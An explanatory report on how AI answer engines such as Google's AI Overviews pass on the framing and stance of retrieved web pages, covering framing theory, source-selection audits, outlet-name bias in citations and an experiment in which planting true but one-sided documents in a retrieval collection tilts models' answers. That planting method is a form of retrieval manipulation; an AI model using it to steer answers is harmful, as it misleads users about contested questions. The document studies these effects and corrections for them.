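# How AI answer engines pass on the value judgements of their sources

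## What is an answer engine, and how can it inherit or launder a framing?

An answer engine searches the web and writes one answer from what it finds, usually with links to some of the pages. The best-known example is Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above the results on many Google searches. ChatGPT search and Perplexity work in broadly the same way. People using an ordinary search engine choose pages from a list, notice who published them, and trust some of them less as a result. They do much less of this when an answer engine gives them a single piece of prose.

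Web pages contain facts, but also judgements about what matters in a dispute, who is to blame for it, and what counts as normal. An answer engine that writes from those pages can repeat the judgements, and it may do so without naming the person or group that made them.

Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), in *I/O 2026*, put AI Overviews at more than 2.5 billion monthly users and AI Mode, the company's conversational search, at more than 1 billion. Most searches still produce no AI answer, however. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending US queries through Google in March and April 2026 and got an AI Overview for 13.7% of them. The share rose to 64.7% for queries phrased as questions and fell markedly for politically sensitive topics. AI Mode made up 6.8% of searches in October data from the traffic-analysis firm Similarweb, according to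 Goodwin (2026), in *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews*.

### From question to linked answer

Answer engines use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). They fetch documents, put them in the prompt (the text a language model receives), and have the model write an answer from them.

The engine starts by turning the question into one or more searches. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a researcher who asks about the latest cancer drugs that target a molecule called CCR8. ChatGPT might first search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and then, after reading the results, send a narrower query such as "CHS-114 conference 2025". If the user has switched on ChatGPT's memory, stored facts can enter the search too, so a vegan who asks for nearby restaurants may get results for vegan ones. Google's guide for website owners describes a similar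 technique called "query fan-out", in which the model generates several related searches and runs them at once. If someone asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, the searches might include "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". Each of these searches assumes a kind of remedy that the user didn't ask for.

A search system then ranks pages for each query. Google states that its AI features rely on its core ranking systems, but Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the domains that AI Overviews cited were absent from the first page of results for the same query. They infer that a separate mechanism selects the sources. But fan-out might explain some of the gap, since it brings in pages from searches that the user never typed.

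Next, the engine puts material from a few of the pages into the prompt, together with the question and an instruction to answer from the sources. In *Search Engines in the AI Era*, Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2025) observed people using Perplexity, Bing Copilot and YouChat, and found that each answer displayed 4.3 sources on average and cited three of them. Engines have changed since then, so these counts may well be out of date, but any system that turns a web search into a few paragraphs has to narrow down its sources to some degree.

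The model writes the answer by combining several pages by different people into one text in a single voice. It determines which points come first, which are left out and what words describe the rest.

Answer engines put links beside the statements they are meant to support, but a linked page may not be where the statement came from. According to Google's *AI features and your website*, the company's models identify further supporting pages while generating the response. A page found at that point can agree with a sentence without being its source. OpenAI warns that citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect, and advises users to open them.

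### Framing, evaluative assumptions and stance

In the standard definition, from Robert Entman's *Framing* (1993), to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more ...", so as to promote a particular view of what the problem is, what causes it, how to judge it morally or what to do about it. His example is the Cold War frame in American foreign news, which presented certain civil wars as problems, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the moral wrong and US support for the other side as the remedy. A frame need not include all four elements, and a single sentence can contain more than one. A frame's omissions may matter as much as its content.

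Two statements can both be true and still frame a subject differently. When a town is considering a bypass, "The bypass will take nine minutes off the drive to the coast" frames it as a matter of journey times, while "The bypass will cross the last water meadow in the valley" frames it as a matter of loss.

An evaluative assumption is a judgement about what is good, bad, normal or important that a text takes for granted. In "The town still has no bypass", the word "still" implies that the bypass is overdue. The sentence gives no reason to build one, and a reader in a hurry may not notice that a reason is needed.

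Stance is whether a text supports, opposes or is neutral on a stated question. For example, "The council should reject the bypass" opposes the bypass. Stance is fairly easy to count because it can be recorded as a label. Framing is harder to identify, and an article that takes no side on the bypass may still frame it as a matter of journey times by discussing nothing else.

So accuracy is no safeguard against framing. Entman recounts an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. With this wording, 72% chose the certain option. Other participants read an equally accurate description of that option, which said that 400 people would die, and only 22%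 chose it.

Entman argued that reporters can follow every rule of objective reporting and still convey one dominant frame, because scattering a few opposing facts through a story is not the same as challenging its frame. This also applies to answer engines. An answer that spends three paragraphs on journey times and closes with "some residents have raised environmental concerns" mentions the other side but still frames the issue around journey times. Entman also cautioned that a frame in a text does not guarantee an effect on readers, who bring their own beliefs.

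### One sentence about rent control

The following example is an invention, including the pages, the findings and the answer. Someone asks an engine, "Should my city adopt rent control?" The engine retrieves five pages:

- a policy page from a landlords' association
- a campaign page from a tenants' union, mostly about families who have had to leave the district
- an academic review, whose authors conclude that tenants in controlled flats stay longer, that some owners sell up, and that the effect on building depends largely on whether the law exempts new homes
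- a local newspaper's report of a council hearing
- a blog post by a property investment firm

The newspaper report contains this sentence: "The association argues that rent control would choke off the supply of new homes." The engine's answer begins: "Rent control would choke off the supply of new homes, although it can help existing tenants stay where they are." A link to the newspaper follows.

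The choice of sources influences the answer before the model starts writing. Three of the five pages (the association's, the newspaper's and the investment firm's) treat the supply of new homes as the main issue, and so does the answer. If the search had returned pages from a second tenants' group and a housing charity instead of the newspaper and the firm, the answer might well have opened with displacement, and either opening could be defended as accurate.

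The answer engine then leaves out who made the claim, which changes what is being claimed. "The association argues that rent control would choke off the supply of new homes" is true if the association argues this, but without the first four words, the sentence is true only if rent control really has that effect. The reporter heard the association make the argument, but nobody at the newspaper vouched for it. The answer engine also leaves out a condition from the academic review, which found that the effect depends on the exemption for new homes.

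The loaded word is "choke off". "Reduce" would have given the direction of the effect. "Choke off" adds harm and a culprit. In the newspaper, readers can put the phrase down to the landlords, who have an interest in it. In the answer it looks like plain description. The loss of the speaker and the loaded word are separate changes, and an engine could make either one without the other:

| Wording in the answer | Speaker | Who seems to have chosen the verb |
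|---|---|---|
| "The landlords' association argues that rent control would choke off the supply of new homes." | named | the association |
| "The landlords' association argues that rent control would reduce the supply of new homes." | named | the engine, in a neutral paraphrase |
| "Rent control would reduce the supply of new homes." | missing | the engine |
| "Rent control would choke off the supply of new homes." | missing | the engine, though the verb is the association's |

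All four versions lead with supply because the retrieved pages did. This is inheritance, in which the answer's framing or stance follows that of the retrieved sources. Laundering is the narrower case in which an inherited judgement appears in the engine's own neutral voice, without the attribution that showed whose it was. The bottom row is a clear example, and the third row is a milder one because it gives a contested forecast without saying who made it. The link doesn't solve the problem in either row, since it leads to a newspaper report that a reader has to open to learn that the sentence was the landlords' argument.

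A statement can still be true when an engine has inherited or laundered its framing. If the same effect had appeared in every city the review covered, the engine could reasonably have written "Rent control reduces the supply of new homes" based on the review, and "landlords argue" would have understated the evidence.

### Where the word "laundering" comes from

Adam Klein, a communication scholar at Pace University, set out a theory of information laundering in a 2012 article, *Slipping Racism into the Mainstream*. Criminals launder money by passing it through sham transactions until its source looks legitimate, and Arjomand, in *Information Laundering and Globalized Media*, sees a parallel in how "dirty information" travels. Klein's theory concerns the laundering of hate speech. He restates it in *Hate Speech in the Information Age* (2017), writing that search engines, political blogs and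 social networks can "unwittingly" turn hate speech into something that passes for accepted knowledge on the web, and that extremist movements gain legitimacy from the content they appear alongside.

In a 2017 article for The Conversation, Klein gave the rumour about Barack Obama's birthplace as an example of laundering. The rumour began on the fringes of the web, found support on more traditional right-wing blogs and ended up on television. Klein wrote that false narratives that take such a route mix with legitimate information and become "washed of their radical origins".

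As in Klein's account of laundering, an answer engine can keep a claim's content while dropping its origin. Klein also allowed that the intermediaries may not know what they are doing. The main difference is that Klein's extremists want to hide the origin of their ideas. They benefit from the disguise, and they build sites that resemble news outlets or think tanks to achieve it. In the rent-control example, the association published under its own name, the reporter attributed the claim correctly, and no engineer set out to help landlords. The opinion is also an ordinary one for an interest group to hold, neither hateful nor obviously false, and it lost its origin in a single rewrite rather than through a chain of blogs and broadcasters. Applied to answer engines, "laundering" therefore describes what happened to the sentence and does not imply intent.

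### Four origins of a slanted answer

Suppose an answer engine gives an answer slanted against rent control. The slant is inherited only if it comes from the retrieved pages. Researchers can test this by swapping those pages for others, keeping the model and the question the same, and checking whether the slant changes.

The model may also have its own leaning. Language models absorb a great deal from their training text, and Venkit and colleagues cite earlier research in which attempts to make a model write only from the documents in its prompt had limited success. If a model is given five even-handed pages and its answer calls rent control "widely discredited", the phrase probably came from training. Asking the model the same question without the pages would give some indication of whether it did.

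The wording of a question can also tilt the answer. Venkit and colleagues had 21 participants ask the engines one-sided questions, such as "Why should zoos exist?" or "Why should zoos not exist?", and 19 of them raised the lack of a rounded view as a problem. One participant said that an answer seemed to conform to the question even though its cited sources covered both the negatives and the positives. This is close to the opposite of inheriting a framing, because the answer lost the balance its sources had. The evidence is thin, since only seven people used each engine, most of them doctoral students or professionals, and the finding rests on what they said in the sessions, without anyone scoring the answers against the cited pages.

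Finally, the model may make claims that its sources don't support. Xu and colleagues broke their AI Overviews into 98,020 separate claims and checked each against the pages cited for it. The cited pages contradicted or conflicted with 4.1% of the claims. Another 7.0% had no counterpart in the page text the researchers could retrieve, though their software may have missed text that supported some of these. The figures cover claims of every kind, so they don't measure how often the model invents value judgements. They do mean that a loaded phrase in an answer may not have come from any of the linked pages.

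In practice, an answer's slant can have more than one origin. Someone who types "Why does rent control fail?" gives the model a slanted question. The engine also builds its searches from those words, so it may well retrieve pages by people who think that rent control fails. An answer based on those pages inherits their slant, but the question's wording helped determine which pages were retrieved. To separate these influences, a researcher needs to know what was in the model's prompt, including any retrieved pages. The links in the answer are an imperfect guide, since an engine may retrieve pages that it never cites and cite pages that it found only while writing.

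## How do ranking and wording decide whose framing is retrieved?

An answer engine can inherit a framing only from the pages it retrieves, and those depend on how the search system ranks pages and how the query is worded. Researchers studied both in ordinary search engines for years before answer engines existed.

### What search engines rank for

*Social and Political Framing in Search Engine Results* (Poudel and Weninger, 2026) lists Google's stated ranking criteria as relevance, quality, usability and context. Google also pays people to rate samples of its results. Under its guidelines, these raters judge how well a page meets the searcher's need and how much experience, expertise, authority and trustworthiness stand behind it. A page can score well on all these criteria whatever its frame. In the rent-control example, the landlords' association and the tenants' union might both publish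 relevant pages by people who know housing well, and the criteria would not determine whether supply or displacement should be the main issue.

Large audits of Google in the late 2010s found little bias towards either American party, according to *How alt-tech users evaluate search engines* (Williams and Carley, 2025). For instance, *Search Media and Elections* (Metaxa, Park and colleagues, 2019) scored the partisanship of the websites Google returned for candidates and found largely similar trends for the two main parties. Williams and Carley also describe interviews from Virginia's 2017 election for governor, in which voters often used Google to research the candidates and treated it as an unbiased intermediary.

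However, a website's leaning is only a rough guide to the text a searcher reads. In *Auditing the Partisanship of Google Search Snippets*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2019) examined snippets, the one to three lines of text under each link. They scored each word and two-word phrase in speeches and letters by 39 US politicians as (R − D) / (R + D), where R and D are its relative frequencies in Republican and Democratic texts. A phrase that Republicans use nine times as often as Democrats scores 0.8. "Death tax" scored 0.98 and "climate crisis" scored −0.91. Democrats call the death tax the "estate tax", so a search for either name already uses one party's wording.

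In October 2018, researchers ran 4,570 political queries and Google's suggested completions of them, then compared each snippet with its source page. Between 54% and 58% of the snippets were more partisan than their pages, and 19% to 24% leaned the opposite way.

Hu and colleagues think it very unlikely that Google intended this. Snippets tend to come from near the top of a page, where journalists often put partisan terms and quotations from politicians. Snippets' short length may also explain part of the gap, since one loaded phrase makes up a larger share of two lines than of a whole article. A search system selects passages as well as pages, and an answer engine that gives its model only the opening of an article could end up with the same quotations.

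### When few good pages exist

A search engine can only rank pages that exist. When few good pages cover a search phrase, anyone who publishes on it can easily rank high. Researchers call this situation a "data void".

Some voids occur because people search before any accurate page can exist. For *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) asked Google "who won jake paul or anthony joshua" in December 2025, on the day of the boxing match but before it had taken place. The AI Overview named Paul as the winner and cited several sources, but only one of them, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account, made that claim.

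Search results can also depend on where the user lives. Searches for abortion providers work worst for people who live far from one, according to Public Health Post's *Just Google It*. One possible reason is that rural areas have fewer providers per crisis pregnancy centre. These centres try to dissuade women from having abortions. Search engines also try to return results that are both relevant and nearby, which would help the centres if they are the closest match.

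AI-written pages may come to fill such gaps. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Detection software classed about 16% of the pages cited in the answers as AI-generated. The researchers note that such pages aren't necessarily of poor quality. The figure also covers all the questions, not just those where gaps exist, so it doesn't show that AI-written pages are filling gaps in particular.

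What people find also depends on who is searching. Bolla Tripodi and Dave (2023), in *Abortion Near Me?*, studied how 42 people in four politically varied North Carolina counties searched for information about abortion. Whether participants found accurate information depended mainly on whether they supported ending a pregnancy. A summary in CITAP's newsletter *Hey Google* adds that search optimisation and advertising left the top results inadequate for what people needed. People on different sides may type different words or choose different links from the same list. Users of an answer engine choose far fewer links, so the wording of their questions probably matters more.

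### Adding a politician's name

Poudel and Weninger tested how a political cue in a query changes the results. They took 57 topics from ProCon.org, a website that sets out the arguments on contested issues, and searched for each topic alone ("neutral"), with "Biden" added ("left") and with "Trump" added ("right"). They ran all the searches within ten hours in late September 2024, using the news sections of Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo, and analysed the top 20 results.

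To study framing, the researchers had GPT-4 sort the headlines by type. "Thematic" headlines, which are about an issue as a whole, were the most common on every engine. When the query included a politician's name, more of the headlines were about conflict or political tactics. The name changed the order of the results very little, though. With or without it, thematic headlines tended to rank high and headlines about single episodes tended to rank low.

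These framing results are fairly weak. When people sorted a sample of the headlines, their agreement was only 0.23 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4 scored higher (0.69) against the labels people agreed on, but those were presumably the easier cases. A headline's framing can also differ from that of its article.

The three engines drew on different outlets. Google favoured NPR, Pew Research, CNN and The Guardian, while Bing strongly favoured MSN, which has the same owner. Poudel and Weninger also used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that places outlets on a scale from extreme left to extreme right. By these ratings, Bing and DuckDuckGo returned sources further to the right than Google did.

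Adding "Trump" to a query made the sources more left-leaning on all three engines, while adding "Biden" made no significant difference. The researchers suggest that the engines may balance queries that look partisan, or that left-leaning outlets may publish more about a politician they oppose. The second explanation seems more likely because it needs no special mechanism, but the data fit both.

Google's sources were also rated the most factually reliable, although the differences were small. The paper's discussion describes DuckDuckGo favourably on this point, but Google's ratings are higher in its statistics. Sources were more reliable for neutral queries than for queries with "Biden" added, while the difference between neutral queries and those with "Trump" added was not clearly significant.

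The study doesn't show that slanted questions retrieve pages from the other side, because it tested names rather than slanted wording. Searching for Trump's name doesn't express an opinion, and his critics do it as often as anyone. Someone who searches for "death tax" or asks why rent control fails has adopted one side's wording.

### The wording of questions to answer engines

Li and Sinnamon (2024), in *Generative AI Search Engines as Arbiters of Public Knowledge*, used opinionated wording. In June 2023 they entered 48 popular searches, such as "vaccination benefits" and "why vaccine mandates are unethical", into ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Perplexity every day for a week. Software scored the tone of the questions and answers from negative to positive, and the two were moderately correlated (0.46). The researchers also read the answers and judged that about 81% of those from Bing Chat and Perplexity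 supported the view in the question, while 10% to 12% opposed it.

Many of the questions contained true views, so support was often the right response. Comparing the systems is more informative. ChatGPT cited no sources in this study, yet its correlation (0.44) was close to those of Bing Chat (0.45) and Perplexity (0.51), so much of the echo probably came from the models themselves and not from slanted retrieval. All three systems have changed a great deal since 2023.

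Even wording with no slant can change the sources, so two people with the same question may read answers based on different pages. Grossman and colleagues made trivial edits to 200 queries, such as turning "what is" into "what's" or adding a question mark. They scored the overlap between the sources listed before and after each edit from 0 to 1, giving more weight to the top of each list. For AI Overviews the overlap was 0.49 after an edit, compared with 0.69 when they ran an identical query twice. Ordinary Google results were steadier, at 0.74 after an edit and 0.86 for an identical query. When the sources changed more, the text of the AI Overview also tended to change more (a correlation of 0.62).

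### How answer engines' sources differ from search results

The edits were a side test in a much larger comparison. Grossman and colleagues sent 11,500 queries to Google in December 2025 and recorded the ordinary first page of results, the AI Overview if there was one, and the answer from Gemini 2.5 Flash with Google Search switched on. All three returned sources for 7,439 of the queries, with about nine pages in each list. The researchers divided the number of pages that two lists shared by the number of different pages in both lists together:

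| Lists compared | All queries | Debate questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overview and ordinary results | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Gemini and ordinary results | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| AI Overview and Gemini | 0.11 | 0.10 |

A score of 0.18 means that 18 of every 100 different pages in the two lists were in both. Chance variation explains only part of the low overlap, since two runs of the same query scored 0.66 for AI Overviews, 0.46 for Gemini and 0.78 for ordinary results. Ordinary search engines also differ from each other. On the measure that gives more weight to the top of the list, Google's ordinary results had less in common with Bing's (0.14) than with AI Overviews (0.23). Low overlap means that the answer comes from different publishers, but it doesn't show whether their views differ.

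The first source in Google's ordinary results came from one of the web's 1,000 most popular sites for 52.7% of queries, compared with 40.0% for AI Overviews and 32.6% for Gemini. Both AI systems cited government and educational institutions less often than ordinary search did, and cited YouTube, which Google owns, more often.

*Navigating the Shift* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found similarly low overlap for other companies' systems, using 1,000 questions about the best products in ten consumer categories. The overlap between the websites the systems cited and Google's top ten ranged from 4% (GPT-4o) to 15% (Perplexity). In a separate set of 300 questions about electronics, 34% of Google's results came from forums and social media, but 8% of GPT-4o's sources and 1% of Claude's did. Those two systems relied mostly on independent media and review sites. A shopper who asked them about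 headphones would have got professional reviewers' ideas of what matters, and much less from people who had bought a pair.

Grossman and colleagues asked ordinary search, AI Overviews and Gemini what each member of the US Congress, and each runner-up at the last election, was known for. Of the sources with a credibility rating, Media Bias/Fact Check considers 10.6% questionable for ordinary results, 11.4% for AI Overviews and 15.0% for Gemini. The gap between AI Overviews and ordinary results is under one percentage point, and only about half of the sources had a rating, so this is hardly evidence that AI Overviews rely on worse sources. Gemini's gap is larger, and it drew more on the fan site Fandom and on Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia.

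On debate questions, such as whether governments should restrict meat consumption to reduce global warming, AI Overviews opened with a yes-or-no answer 33.4% of the time, compared with 5.6% for Gemini. The two systems drew on very different pages, which might explain the gap, but Google may also have set them up to answer differently. Telling these explanations apart would require giving both systems the same pages.

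### The outlet's name

After retrieval, the model still chooses which pages to cite. *Media Source Matters More Than Content* (Dai, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether political leaning affects that choice. The researchers took 1,340 news events from 2024 and found one left-leaning and one right-leaning article on each, as labelled by AllSides, a website that rates American media. They gave a model both articles, with the outlets' names, and a question that either could answer, and the model wrote an answer with citations. They ran each pair in both orders because models can favour whatever comes first.

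The citation lean is (L − R) / (L + R), where L and R are the numbers of citations to left-leaning and right-leaning articles. All five models leaned left, with scores between 5% and 10.6%. This is a modest lean, since a score of 10% means that 55 of every 100 of these citations went to left-leaning articles and 45 to right-leaning ones. Within the same family, larger models leaned further left.

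The researchers then removed or swapped the outlet names and kept the articles the same. When they removed the names, the lean shrank substantially, though a slight preference for the left-leaning articles remained. When they swapped the names, so that a Vox article might be labelled National Review, the preference moved with the names and almost fully reversed. Conventional retrieval software, which matches documents to a query, leaned little in either direction, and swapping the names had only modest effects on it.

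In a further test, GPT-4o identified an article's leaning from its text 64% of the time, when guessing would have been right half the time. With only the outlet's name, it was right 99.8% of the time. This may explain why names matter so much, and the researchers therefore conclude that the outlet matters more than the content.

The conclusion is sound for the choice the study tested, between two articles about the same event. But it concerns citations, and an answer could cite Vox for a date while taking its framing from National Review. The models tested also date from 2024.

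Later work suggests the same. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) had models choose among left, centre and right articles on 3,855 events, with the outlets' names hidden or shown. Showing the names substantially changed their choices. Most models preferred left-leaning and centrist outlets. *How LLMs Fail to Support Fact-Checking* (2025) asked models to check claims using a list of ten outlets. ChatGPT and Claude mostly cited The Washington Post, The New York Times and CNN, and rarely Fox News or the New York Post. The pattern was less clear for Gemini, which ignored the list in 99.4% of cases.

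Asking a model to be fair doesn't seem to help much. When Dai and colleagues added an instruction to keep answers and citations unbiased, the lean to the left grew in nearly all cases. Automatically optimised prompts may work better, since they reduced the influence of outlet names in *Measuring and Mitigating Media Outlet Name Bias in Large Language Models* (2025). Hiding the names would also reduce the lean, but Dai and colleagues advise against it because names help a model tell reputable journalism from unverified pages.

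### Visibility before elections

An engine that cites left-leaning outlets can still return results that are mostly about the right. In *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026) counted the parties and issues that appeared in results just before the 2024 European Parliament and US presidential elections. They used automated browsers in five EU countries and 15 US counties to send neutral queries such as "european parliament elections" to Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo. They also questioned Copilot, which searched the web, and ChatGPT, which did not.

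In Europe, all four search engines mentioned the radical right more than any other political family. On Google, its share of mentions was 30 percentage points above its share in the polls and 17 points above its share of media coverage. In the US, Google mentioned the two parties about equally, but 83% of the issues in its results mattered more to Republican voters. That share fell to 62% when the researchers left out the economy, which voters of both parties care about. The other search engines were more balanced.

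Damião and colleagues counted mentions in headlines and web addresses but did not measure tone, and they acknowledge that many of the mentions may have been hostile or may have come from left-leaning outlets. The latter would fit Poudel and Weninger's finding that adding "Trump" to a query brought in more left-leaning sources. An outlet can cover a party heavily while condemning it, and an answer engine that retrieved such coverage might reproduce both the choice of subject and the condemnation.

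The chatbots' answers were more balanced overall, though ChatGPT also mentioned the radical right more often than polls or past results would predict. The mix of US issues in Copilot's answers closely resembled the mix in Bing's results. Microsoft owns both products, so Copilot may have inherited its priorities from Bing. The evidence is slight, since the researchers collected only 77 US answers from the two chatbots combined.

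### Company, country and language

Commercial interests and language also affect the choice of sources. *Who Anchors AI Overviews in Health?* (Zha and Chang, 2026) collected 1,920 responses that Google and Baidu, China's largest search engine, gave to health queries across 12 countries. In the US, Google cited YouTube most often, ahead of the Mayo Clinic and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Baidu most often cited Bohe, an independent medical site, followed by several of Baidu's own services. YouTube citations are hard to interpret because the most-cited channels included both those of major hospitals and a general entertainment channel.

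The language of a query greatly affected how many of the cited sources were local. When the researchers asked Google questions in English from South Korea, 2.7% of the cited sources were local, compared with 36.4% when they asked the same questions in Korean. In Japan the share rose from 16.6% to 57.5%. The researchers identified local sources by the country endings of web addresses, so they probably missed local institutions with ".com" addresses, but that is unlikely to explain differences this large. People in these countries who search in English therefore mostly get the assumptions of American and international institutions about what is normal in medicine.

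In a study that used automated scoring, Baidu's answers about Traditional Chinese Medicine were more supportive than Google's and also contained clearer safety warnings. These differences may come from Chinese sources, but the companies' models and policies also differ, and the study can't separate these influences.

### Publishers that engines cannot read

Publishers can also keep their views out of the sources an answer engine uses by telling a company's crawler, the software that collects pages, not to visit their sites. Grossman and colleagues found 21 popular publishers that Google's ordinary results and AI Overviews both used regularly but that Gemini never cited. They include The New York Times, CNN, the BBC, Reuters, NPR and Nature. All 21 block Google-Extended, the setting that controls whether Google may use a site's content to train Gemini and support its answers.

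AI Overviews were also less likely than ordinary search to cite sites that use this block, although Google says the block has no effect on AI Overviews. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for the sites' popularity and subject, and they could not explain it.

Blocking may also change the mix of sources available to answer engines. Allaham and Diakopoulos cite research in which reputable news sites blocked AI crawlers more often than misinformation sites did. Blocking also makes the laboratory findings on political lean harder to apply to live engines. Dai and colleagues gave their models both articles, but a live engine cannot favour The New York Times or CNN if it has no access to them, so a model that prefers left-leaning outlets might still cite few of them.

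Paywalls could have a similar effect if an engine can read only the first paragraphs of an article. Licensing deals could have the opposite effect by giving an engine access that its competitors lack. Counting an outlet's citations before and after it signs a deal would show how much this access matters.

### Reliability or political bias?

A preference for left-leaning outlets need not be political. Damião and colleagues point out that media ratings place many widely trusted American outlets on the left. An engine that selected sources only for reliability would therefore cite left-leaning outlets more often, and would meet the standards of search-quality ratings in doing so.

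The name-swapping experiment can't rule this out, because an outlet's name carries a reputation for accuracy as well as a political leaning. Putting the name of The New York Times on a conservative article transfers both. Poudel and Weninger's results have the same problem, since Google's sources were both further left and more reliable than those of the other two engines. The experiment does show that the models' citations didn't depend mainly on the reliability of the article itself, because the same text gained or lost citations when its label changed. At best, the models used the outlet's reputation as a shortcut, which is reasonable but can be wrong about a particular article.

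Even if reliability explained the whole preference, an engine that kept choosing the same outlets would still pass on their framing.

*Wikipedia's news sources show a moderate liberal leaning* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study which found that the news outlets that English Wikipedia cites leaned moderately liberal, even after accounting for their factual reliability. To separate reliability from politics in answer engines too, researchers could repeat the experiment by Dai and colleagues with pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning outlets that have equal reliability ratings. If the lean disappeared, reliability would probably explain it. If it persisted, politics would be a stronger candidate, although models might also favour more famous outlets.

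Using invented outlets would remove the effect of fame. A model could be given descriptions of four unknown newspapers, one for each combination of conservative or liberal politics and rare or frequent corrections. If it chose sources only by reliability, it would pick a newspaper that rarely has to correct its stories, whatever its politics. For real outlets, the reliability ratings would also need checking, since the raters may be politically biased. Fact-checkers from both parties could examine the claims in a sample of articles without seeing who published them.

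## How far does a one-sided set of sources tilt the answer?

In *Factual Yet One-Sided*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested whether models write even-handed answers from one-sided sources. They changed the documents behind 210 contested questions on 42 topics, such as whether shops should sell birth control without a prescription.

### Adding true documents from one side

The researchers started with about 52,000 documents, which already included arguments for and against each topic from ProCon.org. They then added up to seven short AI-written documents per topic, all arguing the same side. Two people checked 252 of the 588 added documents and judged that the sources supported every verifiable claim in them.

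For each question, retrieval software picked five documents, and Claude Opus 4.8 used them to write an answer of three to five sentences. Another model labelled each answer as supportive (+1), neutral (0) or opposed (−1). The stance score is the average of these labels, excluding refusals and blocked answers. For example, 100 supportive, 88 neutral and 22 opposed answers would give a score of (100 − 22) / 210, or about +0.37. The labels seem fairly reliable, since 45 in a sample of 50 matched reference labels that one of the researchers had reviewed.

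The share of added documents is n / (N + n), where N is the number of ProCon documents that a topic already had and n is the number added. Adding seven to a topic with 30 gives 7/37, or 18.9%. The shares in this table are averages over the 42 topics, and they leave out neutral encyclopedia articles and documents on other subjects:

| Share of added documents | Score when they were all in favour | Score when they were all against |
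|---|---|---|
| 6.4% | +0.115 | −0.129 |
| 11.9% | +0.230 | −0.197 |
| 14.4% | +0.297 | −0.234 |
| 18.9% | +0.373 | −0.325 |

With nothing added, the score was +0.043. At the highest share, it rose by 0.33 in one direction and fell by 0.37 in the other. A rise of 0.33 is equivalent to 69 answers moving from neutral to supportive, or about 35 moving from opposed to supportive. The smallest shift, to +0.115, is less certain because its 95% confidence interval, +0.014 to +0.215, includes the starting score.

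Four models from other companies moved in the same directions when the share was 18.9%. With supportive documents added, their scores ranged from +0.318 (Gemma 4) to +0.495 (Llama 4 Maverick). With opposing documents added, they ranged from −0.095 (Gemma 4) to −0.424 (DeepSeek V4 Pro). The researchers didn't report these models' scores with nothing added, but the gap between a model's two scores can be calculated without that baseline. The gap was 0.41 for Gemma and about 0.8 for each of the other three, compared with 0.70 for Claude.

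These effects are large for added documents that made up less than a fifth of the collection, and the mix of the five documents the model read partly explains them. At the highest share, an average of 1.74 of the five (35%) were added documents when these were in favour, and 1.42 (28%) when they were against, so they were overrepresented in what was retrieved. One possible reason is that they were all short, at 45 to 82 words, while the original arguments ran to as many as 361. Some of the other three or so documents presumably took the same side, but Yang and colleagues don't give their stances.

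### Choosing documents by stance

The researchers then tried two ways of correcting the tilt. In the first, software sorted the 20 highest-ranked documents by stance and chose two supporting, two opposing and one neutral, looking further down the ranking if it ran short. In the second, the prompt warned the model that the documents might be unbalanced and told it to weigh the strongest evidence on each side even-handedly. These are the scores at a share of 18.9%:

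| Correction | Added documents in favour | Added documents against |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.373 | −0.325 |
| Instruction only | +0.256 | −0.291 |
| Balanced documents only | +0.153 | +0.038 |
| Both | +0.024 | +0.019 |

Balancing the documents removed 59% of the tilt in one direction and 88% in the other. Instructing the model to be fair, without balancing the documents, removed 31% and 10%, respectively. A model that has to write only from its documents can't add an argument that is missing from all of them.

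The balanced sets still contained about one added document on average, so the correction worked mainly by putting other views beside the added ones. Yang and colleagues also tried a standard method that picks documents whose content differs from those already chosen, though five documents can use different arguments and still all reach the same conclusion. When the added documents were against, this method let fewer of them through than balancing did (0.90 per question compared with 0.99), yet the answers leaned further (−0.148 compared with +0.038).

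Sorting documents by stance can go wrong when an author supports one thing by attacking another. On a question about electronic voting machines, two documents defended the machines by condemning online voting. Because of their hostile tone, the software classified them as opposed to the machines and used them to fill both places meant for opposing documents. The model therefore received four supportive documents, one neutral document and no opposing ones.

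The two corrections together also improved answers when nobody had added anything. An AI judge's rating for coverage of the relevant arguments rose from 4.0 to 4.5 out of 5, while its rating for how well the sources supported the answer barely changed. Ordinary retrieval had apparently left out some available arguments. Equal numbers for each side may still be the wrong aim where one side has stronger evidence.

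### How far the result applies to live engines

The experiment gave the model little room to depart from its sources. The prompt required a direct answer, allowed only the documents as evidence, and barred the model from refusing or calling them insufficient. A live engine can search again, use what the model learned in training, or state that the evidence is thin. It may also read more than five short passages. The added documents were planted to make the set one-sided, and they were more uniform than the pages an ordinary search returns. The size of the tilt could therefore be quite different in practice, although its direction would probably be the same.

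A stance score near zero doesn't show that individual answers were balanced, because a set of 105 supportive and 105 opposed answers scores zero, and so does a set of 210 neutral ones. The score also doesn't show whether an answer named the people who held a view, so the experiment measures inheritance of stance but not laundering.

In *MillStone*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) gave nine models human-written arguments on 107 issues from ProCon. They worded the questions neutrally and made the models choose a side after seeing no arguments, arguments for one side only, three arguments for one side and one for the other, or equal numbers for both. With no arguments, Claude 3.5 Haiku split evenly on whether to take down historic statues. It supported removal every time when it saw only arguments for it, and opposed removal 97.2% of the time when it saw only arguments against.

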